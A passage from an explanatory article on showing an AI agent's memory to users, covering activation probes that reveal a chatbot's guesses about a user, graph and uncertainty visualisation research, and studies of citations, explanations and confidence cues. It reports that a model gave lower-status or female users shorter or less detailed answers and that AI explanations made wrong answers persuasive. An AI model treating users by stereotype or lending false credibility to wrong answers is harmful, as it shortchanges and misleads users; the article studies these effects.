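After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on synthetic conversations. Across all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. These figures measure how often the top guess was right, not whether the displayed percentages were calibrated.

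Participants strongly wanted to see the model's guesses, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. Nearly half found biased replies by changing the settings. One who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after lowering the socioeconomic status. Some women received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses, and discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. Five said seeing the guesses was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy.

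The researchers also tested whether the internal values affect replies. They asked 30 questions per characteristic, changed the activations in opposite directions and had GPT-4 match each reply to its setting. GPT-4 matched the replies correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. The researchers made these changes with a second set of probes, because the probes behind the displayed percentages steered the model less effectively (80% to 90% for three characteristics and 93% for the fourth). The displayed guess is therefore closely related to what shapes the reply, but not identical to it.

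A wrong guess about the user can still be good evidence about the model. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. The false entry "Maya is vegetarian" could likewise explain why the agent keeps leaving out steakhouses.

TalkTuner's method requires access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models don't normally give to outsiders. It also covers only characteristics that the developers chose in advance. Showing whether a model represents Maya as a vegetarian would require another probe and conversations to train it on.

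## How should a memory graph and its probabilities be drawn?

People can misread a screen even when everything on it is accurate. Researchers have spent decades testing how people read networks and probabilities. They mostly used examples like recipes, airports and bus times, but some of their findings apply to memory graphs.

### What a node's position means

A node-link drawing shows entities as dots, called nodes, and relations as lines, called edges. A memory graph doesn't store positions, so a program has to decide where to put each node. One common method, force-directed layout, treats every edge as a spring that pulls its two nodes together, while all the nodes push each other apart. The program starts with the nodes in arbitrary places and moves them a little at a time until the forces nearly balance. Connected nodes usually end up near each other, and few nodes overlap.

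The distance between nodes therefore gives a rough idea of which ones are connected, but it is unrelated to whether a belief is true or important. In a drawing of Maya's memory, "lentils" and "dentist" might be side by side only because both connect to Maya and there was space for them. The line from Maya to "vegetarian" might be shorter than the line to "fish" even if the evidence for it is weaker. Whether a node is on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, has no meaning either. PolyMemDB's demonstration graph has several disconnected pieces, and the gaps between them don't represent any relation in the data.

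People read meaning into a node's position in a graph. *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (Ren, Marusich and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1997 experiment in which McGrath and colleagues drew the same 12-person communication network in five arrangements. The arrangement changed participants' ratings of how prominent some of the people were and how important they were as bridges between others. Layout seems to matter less when people follow lines. In a 1998 experiment by Purchase, people found paths through a 17-node graph about equally well with eight layout methods, though accuracy was somewhat lower with one. So a person could correctly trace the line from Maya to "vegetarian" but overestimate the entry's importance because it is near the centre.

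### Node-link drawings and matrices

In experiments, the usual alternative to a node-link drawing is an adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell wherever two nodes are connected. No lines cross in a matrix, but readers have to look up names along its sides.

In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) compared node-link drawings with matrices on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. They also varied the density, a measure of how many of the possible edges exist. The seven tasks included estimating the number of nodes, finding a particular node and finding a path between two nodes. With more than 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks. Path finding was the only task on which they consistently did better with node-link drawings.

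Two later experiments used sparser networks based on realistic data, and their results favoured node-link drawings more. Ren and colleagues gave 600 people either a node-link drawing or one of two matrices, which differed in how they ordered the names. Each person answered 17 questions about a network of 20 or 50 people, such as whether two of them were connected within three steps. People using the node-link drawing were more accurate, and took 23% less time than those using one matrix and 19% less than those using the other. With the larger network, people were slower and less accurate on average, and the node-link drawing's lead was smaller. The gap in speed also narrowed as matrix users practised, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of it.

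*Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2019) used networks closer in size to PolyMemDB's. One connected cooking ingredients that often occur together in recipes, and the other connected US airports. The 864 participants could zoom, pan and highlight nodes, and each did some of the 14 tasks with either a node-link diagram or an adjacency matrix. Node-link users were more accurate on five of eight tasks about connections, including judging how far apart two nodes were. They were also better at recalling information they had looked up a few minutes earlier. Matrix users were better at finding neighbours that two nodes shared, and they were faster or more accurate on three of four tasks about groups of nodes.

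Matrix users had particular trouble when a node was far from the labels. In one example, they found 79% of a node's neighbours when it was near the top of the grid, but only 50% when it was at the bottom. Both displays frustrated people. Tedious zooming and panning was the second most common theme in the comments, and one participant found paths of more than two or three connections almost impossible to follow. Most participants in the airport study had little experience with network drawings, and so would most people checking their own agent's memory.

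The table compares these networks with PolyMemDB's graph:

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, small | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ren and colleagues, large | 50 | 71 | 1.42 | 0.06 |
| PolyMemDB's demonstration | 229 | 221 | 0.97 | 0.008 |
| Okoe and colleagues, ingredients | 258 | 1,090 | 4.22 | 0.032 |
| Okoe and colleagues, airports | 332 | 2,126 | 6.40 | 0.039 |

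Density here is the number of edges divided by the number of possible pairs of nodes. It falls as a network grows unless each node gains more edges, so edges per node is more useful for comparing networks. PolyMemDB's graph has nearly as many nodes as the ingredients network but only a fifth as many edges.

This difference may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results for finding common neighbours. Ren and colleagues found that node-link drawings were much better than matrices for this task, perhaps because there were few lines to follow. When a graph has four to six times as many edges as nodes, scanning two rows of a matrix may be easier. Ren and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to this task in a graph like PolyMemDB's.

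In a sparse graph of 229 nodes, readers will probably have the most difficulty finding the right node. Okoe and colleagues suggest that readers of a node-link drawing have to search in two dimensions and keep track of where they have already looked. A matrix avoids this but would waste space for PolyMemDB's graph, because fewer than 1% of the matrix's 52,441 cells would be filled.

None of these experiments establishes how many nodes a graph can have before people can no longer read it. In *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies*, Okoe and Jianu (2015) revisited Ghoniem and colleagues' experiment and found that small changes to the tasks and to how people interacted with the graph could change the results significantly.

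### Making a large graph easier to read

The simplest remedy is to draw only part of the graph, as PolyMemDB does beside an answer. Researchers call the part of a network around one node an ego network. *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations* (Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways to show one: a matrix and straight-line, layered and radial node-link drawings.

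A small drawing of Maya's diet might contain only Maya, her sister, "vegetarian", "meat" and "fish". If both women had a line to "vegetarian", Maya could quickly spot the mistake. But a small drawing can also leave out important evidence. If the system has accidentally created two nodes for Maya, a drawing centred on one of them may omit her remark about fish.

Filtering can also make the graph smaller. According to Ren and colleagues, intelligence analysts cut large networks down to a manageable number of key people, typically about 20 nodes, with 50 near the upper limit. A memory dashboard could similarly filter by date, person or topic.

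Filtering by confidence is riskier. Zhang, Adar and Hullman (2021) note in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Graphs with Network Hypothetical Outcome Plots (NetHOPs)* that analysts often remove edges below a chosen threshold, but that a threshold that preserves the network's structure is hard to find. Filtering can also hide disputed beliefs from someone checking a memory, because those beliefs tend to have low scores. "Maya is vegetarian" has a net reliability of about −0.05 in PolyMemDB's calculation, so a filter for reliable beliefs would hide the entry Maya most needs to see. A filter that shows only low-scoring beliefs would be more useful to her.

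A stable layout helps people find a node again. Running a layout program twice on the same data can put the nodes in different places, so someone who remembers that the diet entries were at the lower left has to search for them again. Keeping old nodes in place avoids this, but the drawing may become less tidy as the system adds new ones.

For many checks, a plain table with one row for each belief and columns for the subject, relation, object, date and score may be better than any of these drawings. Maya could sort it by date or search for "diet" without finding a dot among 229 others. The experiments above did not include such a table, but Okoe and colleagues' explanation of why a list of labels is easy to search applies to it too. A drawing is more useful for questions about indirect connections, such as how a message about Maya's sister led to an entry about Maya.

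### Percentages, words and bars

Once someone finds a belief, the screen may also have to show how probable it is. Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that people interpret the same word differently and that context can change its meaning. "Maya probably avoids peanuts" might suggest a different probability from "Maya probably likes jazz", because a mistake about peanuts could be dangerous. A percentage is more precise, but 83% looks exact even when it is a language model's rough guess.

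Fernandes and colleagues also describe a common mistake in which people take a measure of uncertainty for something else. For example, when a weather forecast gives a range for the day's highest temperature, people may take the bottom of the range for the day's lowest temperature. Similarly, if a memory display shows "Maya likes Thai food" with a bar that is 80% full, someone could easily think the bar measures how much she likes it. A label such as "chance that this is true" would help, provided the score is a probability.

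A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count, such as 3 in 10 instead of 30%. Zhang, Adar and Hullman cite evidence that this can make probabilities easier to reason about. On a memory page, the wording might be "of 10 entries with this score, about 8 are true". This is clear, but it is also a claim about calibration. If the developer hasn't checked a sample of entries against the truth, the claim is unsupported, and the clear wording makes it more misleading.

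### Dot plots for bus arrivals

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether displaying uncertainty improves decisions. Participants used a version of a real transit app to decide when to go to a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. The coins became a cash bonus. After each of up to 40 decisions, participants saw when the bus came and what they had earned.

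The researchers analysed data from 408 people, each of whom used one of ten displays. One showed only the predicted arrival time. Three added a sentence giving the chance, set at 60%, 85% or 99%, that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later. The other six were different types of chart, including quantile dot plots, which divide a probability distribution into equal parts and draw each part as a dot above a timeline. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. Someone willing to miss the bus one time in ten can count two dots from the left and get to the stop at the time the second dot marks.

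Each choice was scored by the average payoff it would bring, as a share of the best possible average. By the last decision, people with the 50-dot plot reached 97%, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. A cumulative chart, which showed the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well.

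Text that gave a 60% or 99% probability worked fairly close to as well as the better charts, while text that gave an 85% probability was little better than no information about uncertainty. A single sentence may give a probability that doesn't suit the decision, whereas the dots let people choose their own level of risk.

Using more dots in a dot plot doesn't always help. Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier study of bus displays in which people's estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dot plots than with the other charts tested. This advantage disappeared on small screens when the plots had many dots, probably because people stopped counting them.

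Two features of the bus experiment limit what it can show about agent memory. The simulated buses arrived with the probabilities shown on the display, so the display was perfectly calibrated. People also saw the result of each decision and learned from it. Maya's agent may give poorly calibrated probabilities, and she may never find out whether she would have liked a restaurant it left out.

The bus arrivals also had a range of possible times. "Maya is vegetarian" is either true or false, so a dot plot could show nothing more than a single probability, such as 16 of 20 dots filled for 80%. Dot plots would be more useful when an agent remembers an uncertain quantity, such as how much Maya usually spends on dinner. The dots could show that most of the likely amounts are between $20 and $35, with a few near $80 for special occasions.

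### Animated samples

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from a probability distribution. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that these animations helped people judge how reliably one quantity exceeded another. Viewers need little statistical knowledge, because more probable outcomes appear in more frames.

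Zhang, Adar and Hullman applied this method to networks. In their display, NetHOPs, an edge with a probability of 0.7 appears in about 70% of the frames. They tested it with 51 network experts, who looked at 150 sampled versions of each of two networks, one of who asked whom for advice and one of friendships. The experts estimated properties such as the length of the shortest path between two people and how often a particular edge appeared.

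Participants' answers were within 11% of the truth on average. They were best at estimating the number of people with no connections. Density was the hardest to estimate, and some of these estimates were centred about 40 percentage points from the correct value. When participants could adjust the animation themselves, the most accurate quarter chose a somewhat more stable layout than the least accurate quarter. They also showed each frame for longer, about 1 second compared with 0.8.

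The study had no comparison group that saw an ordinary drawing, so it doesn't show that animation is better. The participants were also unusually skilled. Only 56 of the 173 people recruited passed a test of basic network knowledge.

An animation is a slow way to communicate the probability of a single belief. The 1,000 sampled networks in *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023) take more than three minutes to play once, even at 0.2 seconds per frame. Animation could be more helpful for several related beliefs. If "Maya is vegetarian" and "Maya avoids meat" come from the same message, they should appear and disappear together. But PolyMemDB doesn't record how triples depend on each other, and an animation that sampled them independently would sometimes show the first belief without the second.

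### Uncertain edges

A dashboard can also show probability on the edges, by making uncertain lines thinner, blurrier, paler or dashed. People may not read blur and paleness accurately, even though these cues seem intuitive, according to the University of Washington course slides *CSE442 Uncertainty*. Zhang, Adar and Hullman argue that width and blur are unsuitable for dense networks, because every edge that might exist has to appear, and readers must combine their judgments of each line's width or blur to assess a whole path.

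Even in a sparse memory graph, small differences in probability would be hard to see from line width. If a belief with probability 1 has a line 10 pixels wide, beliefs at 0.8 and 0.9 differ by one pixel. A thick line between two people might also suggest a close friendship rather than a high probability. Dashes are poorly suited to a continuous scale, but solid lines could show what Maya stated and dashed lines what the system inferred. The exact probability could go in the panel that opens when she clicks the line.

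Schulz, Nocaj and colleagues (2017) developed a probabilistic graph layout that shows uncertainty through the positions of the nodes. The program samples many possible networks, lays them out consistently and blends them into one still picture. Each node becomes a cloud of positions, and the program bundles the edges to reduce clutter. Zhang, Adar and Hullman point out that this makes the whole picture easier to read but hides the uncertainty of individual edges, which someone checking whether Maya is vegetarian needs to see.

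Many of these designs aim to make doubtful patterns less visible. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) calls this signal suppression, and gives examples of charts in which a trend disappears when the data are too uncertain to support it. This helps people avoid drawing conclusions from a trend that may not exist. But someone looking for mistakes in an agent's memory needs to notice doubtful beliefs, and fading them makes it harder to spot errors that the agent still acts on.

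### Three ways to draw a disputed fact

PolyMemDB's example about Alice and Project Apollo has strong evidence on both sides. Wang and Lu report no user study, and none of the experiments above tested displays like the ones compared here. The comparison is therefore an inference from the formulas and from the mistakes people make with similar displays.

| Display | What it would show for Alice | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
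|---|---|---|
| Single score, net reliability | 0.22 | She probably wasn't involved |
| Single score, support only | 47% | The evidence is weak on both sides |
| Two-sided bar | 99.5% for, 53% against | Her involvement is about twice as likely to be true as false |
| Four-part bar | 47.2% support only, 52.3% conflict, 0.3% opposition only, 0.2% no evidence | Almost nothing counts against it |

A single score is the easiest display to misread, because the same observations produce different numbers depending on how the score is calculated and drawn. Net reliability runs from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.22 would fill 61% of an ordinary bar. Depending on the design, readers could see 22%, 47% or 61% for the same fact. A single score also can't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

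A two-sided bar starts in the middle, with support extending to the right and opposition to the left. Both sides are long when the evidence conflicts and short when there is little evidence, so readers can tell these cases apart without learning PolyMemDB's formulas. The percentages can still confuse people, since 99.5% and 53% add up to more than 100%. They measure the strength of the evidence on each side, not shares of a total or rival probabilities. Labels such as "strong support" and "moderate opposition" might prevent this mistake, although people would also differ in how they interpret those words.

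A four-part bar contains more information and adds up to 100%, but it makes the opposing evidence in Alice's case hard to see. When support is close to the maximum, nearly all the opposition counts as conflict, and very little is left in the "opposition only" part. On a bar 300 pixels wide, this part would be less than one pixel wide, so a reader looking for the colour that means "against" would hardly find any. People might also read the conflict part as a 52% chance that the records are wrong. The four-part bar may suit a developer who knows the formulas, but a two-sided bar is probably better for users.

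None of the three displays shows whether Alice was contributing in September, which is what the user asked. A timeline would do this better. It could mark each observation on its date, above the line if it supports the claim and below if it opposes it. The temporary reassignment would appear below the line in the third quarter, and the successful delivery above it near the end. For Maya, the timeline would place her remark about being off meat at 2 March and her remark about fish at 20 March, each linked to the original message.

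If the system has stored one remark several times, the timeline should draw it as a single mark.

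## Do evidence and confidence beside an answer help people judge it?

Maya might read a timeline or a two-sided bar correctly and still be no better at deciding whether to believe her agent. Researchers have tested whether showing evidence and confidence improves such decisions, mostly by asking people to judge answers from chatbots and AI search engines. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, geography and trivia, so some findings apply to agent memory better than others.

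### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose Maya's agent gives her 100 answers that draw on its memory, and 80 of them are right:

| | 80 right answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maya accepts | 64 (appropriate) | 12 (overreliance) |
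| Maya rejects | 16 (underreliance) | 8 (appropriate) |

She judges 72 of the 100 correctly. A new display could change this in different ways. A row of official-looking links might make her trust every answer more, while a link to the right message might help her notice mistakes:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
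| None | 64 | 12 | 76 | 72 |
| Raises trust in everything | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Helps her notice mistakes | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

A study that measured only trust, or how often people accept an AI's answers, would find the trust-raising display more successful. That display improves Maya's results a little, but only because most of the answers are right. If the agent were right half the time and she accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, the display would reduce the number she judges correctly from 60 to 55. Higher trust is therefore not a benefit in itself. Participants' overall accuracy in an experiment likewise depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included. In two of the experiments below, half the answers were wrong.

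Judging people by results can be unfair. If an agent is right 99% of the time and checking an answer takes an hour, it makes sense to accept a trivial answer unchecked, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether relying on it was a sensible policy. The experiments below mostly measure outcome-graded reliance.

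### Explanations and sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. An AI called Theta offered an answer to each and was right on half. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Each explanation was a paragraph of supporting details, which did not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. The linked pages were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

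The table shows how often participants' final answers were right. The last column is a projection for an AI that is right 75% of the time, close to the share of GUM's propositions that users rated as accurate.

| What accompanied Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average | Projection, AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 63.0% |
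| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 65.7% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

Sources alone had the best average in the experiment, but the combination does best in the projection because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. The projection assumes that people would behave the same way if they met fewer errors, and it counts every mistake equally. For an entry about an allergy, accepting a false statement could be much worse than doubting a true one, so a developer might reasonably prefer the display that helps people catch more errors.

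People accepted wrong answers very often even without an explanation, partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had answered wrongly in a pilot study. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers in general, but the comparisons between displays are still useful.

Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. When it gave no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so participants evidently could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% would have asked one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. The drop was about as large when Theta was wrong.

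Some explanations did help people, because they contained contradictions. Theta wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. When an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers did not plant them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. A model that contradicts itself less often would give people fewer such clues.

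Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who opened a source also spent longer on each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people opened sources.

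A small experiment is consistent with the result for explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so people who accepted every answer would probably have done much better. Underreliance was therefore a bigger problem here than overreliance. Participants who were surer of their own view were also less willing to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI, with the odds falling by about 42% for each additional point of confidence.

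### Citations that few people check

Kim and colleagues' experiment used good sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how unrelated citations affect people's trust in an answer. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, replies had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations found by a web search on the reply, while others saw citations taken from replies to earlier participants' questions.

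Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so one citation had about the same effect as several. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that choosing them at random lowered it by 0.27. They report that even random citations increased trust, but these figures suggest the increase was small, about 0.13 points above the level with no citations.

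A citation counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, or about 10%. When participants checked random citations, their average trust in the reply was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in replies without citations. So checking appears to remove the extra trust that a random citation adds. However, people who already doubted a reply may have been more likely to check its citations, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of what they found.

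Finding an irrelevant citation had no detectable effect on people's trust in later replies. Similarly, if Maya found that one entry on her memory page linked to the wrong message, she might still trust the links beside the other entries.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 adults, whom they recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated their trust in each on a seven-point scale. Different groups saw the same text with different additions:

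| Addition to the AI's answer | Change in trust, in points | Change in time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| References with links | +0.09 | 5.9 seconds more |
| Coloured marks for the AI's certainty | −0.16 | 5.1 seconds less |
| Explanation of how AI search works | No significant change | No significant change |

To test whether the quality of references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. People shown references looked at answers for longer, especially at the start, but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. The effect of references was larger among people without a college degree.

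The effects on trust are small, at less than a fifth of a point. The result for time may matter more. People who saw certainty marks spent less time on the answers and clicked less, even though the marks should encourage them to examine doubtful passages. Perhaps they dismissed the answer and moved on.

Li and Aral conclude that these marks lower trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because some answers had only orange marks, for low certainty, and others had both orange and green, but none had only green. Trust was about a third of a point lower with orange marks alone than with both colours, so people did respond to the difference. Li and Aral designed the marks to be independent of the information in the answers, and neither they nor Ding and colleagues measured whether people could tell true answers from false ones. Both experiments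 show that evidence can increase trust without justification, but not whether it improves judgement.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They showed people the model's answer with its usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions. Two of the three groups of questions were multiple-choice, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and the third was trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

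The table gives ranking scores, as in the tests of Confidence Reasoning Graphs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by being too confident.

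In another set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty, typically nine words long. That difference is too small to show that shorter text is better. A long justification on a memory page could also make a weak belief look stronger.

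To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two already matched. Readers' confidence in these responses was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to fit the data, but other cut-offs gave similar results. The improvement is simulated, because nobody used a system that adjusted its wording this way.

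Participants also had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make those choices more accurate. People could recognise that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. When they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Maya would have much less trouble with this, because she knows whether she eats fish.

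People respond strongly to the exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
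| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People relied on an answer with no expression of certainty as much as on one that said "I'm fairly sure". Most memory pages list entries this way, so people may read them as fairly certain even when the system has only a weak inference. But adding "maybe" to every doubtful entry could lead people to ignore many entries that are true.

Even accurate confidence scores can't identify most errors without also casting doubt on many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published tests of models on factual questions and finds that most ranking scores lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers, leaving fewer than 40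 of every 100 answers. If Maya's agent scored its beliefs equally well, she would have to check more than 60 of every 100 herself to get the same error rate in the rest.

### When doubt is in the wrong place

Confidence displays can be badly calibrated, and *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) shows some of the consequences. It gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine that got four of the eight right, and a fourth group had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The researchers assigned this wording at random, so doubt was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Participants could also search the internet.

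The table gives the estimated share of correct final answers:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI with no expression of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with doubt in general terms | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt improved people's accuracy by about nine percentage points over the plain AI. The smaller gain from the general wording was not statistically significant. People with no AI were the most accurate, largely because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the plain version would beat having no AI once it was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 58% for the version with first-person doubt.

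The random expressions of doubt probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people searched the internet after 34% of doubtful answers, compared with 23% of the others. This also explains why accuracy could rise here when it didn't in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, where people had to answer from their own knowledge and the model's response.

In the group that saw the general wording, expressing doubt about a right answer reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, while doubt about a wrong answer raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. With these figures, random doubt would reduce overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, because the loss on right answers would outweigh the gain on wrong ones. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system.

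An agent that expressed doubt about random entries in Maya's memory would at first make her check more of them. But she would discover that most of the entries it doubted were true, and might stop paying attention. The experiment had only eight questions in one session, so it couldn't measure this.

### What researchers found in 2020

Two experiments from before ChatGPT shaped this debate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) asked 72 people to use details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, participants could switch to the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, and these numbers closely matched how often the AI was right.

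Participants who saw the scores used the AI more when its confidence was high, and seemed to use it less when its confidence was below 60%. Without the scores, participants relied on it about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the scores therefore calibrated participants' trust, but did not make their final predictions more accurate.

This happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it anyway. When it was low, they were right to be suspicious, but their own predictions were even less accurate than the AI's. The researchers expected confidence to be more useful where people know things that the AI doesn't. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one version of the AI, but that version was almost as accurate as the full one, and the change made no significant difference.

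Nine other people saw a chart of how much each detail had influenced the AI's prediction. The chart didn't help them decide when to trust the AI, but a group of nine is too small to rule out a useful effect.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested evidence and confidence together. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer.

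On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change accuracy (88%). The results for the other two tasks were similar. Explanations written by one of the researchers didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either. Every group with AI help saw confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

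The small overall change hid larger changes in particular cases. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily see most of its mistakes there, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to ignore the AI.

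They also designed a display that changed with the AI's confidence. At high confidence it explained only the preferred answer, and at low confidence it also gave the case for the alternative. This led people to accept fewer low-confidence answers, but overall accuracy did not improve. A memory page could similarly show opposing evidence prominently when a belief has a low score. Maya's page would show her remark about fish, and she would know which side was right, unlike the participants.

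### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to read it, so they may do the task themselves or just accept the AI's answer.

Their experiments support this argument. When the task was harder to do alone, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. Overreliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for getting the task right. Participants were also willing to give up money for an AI with clearer explanations, which suggests that they valued the effort saved.

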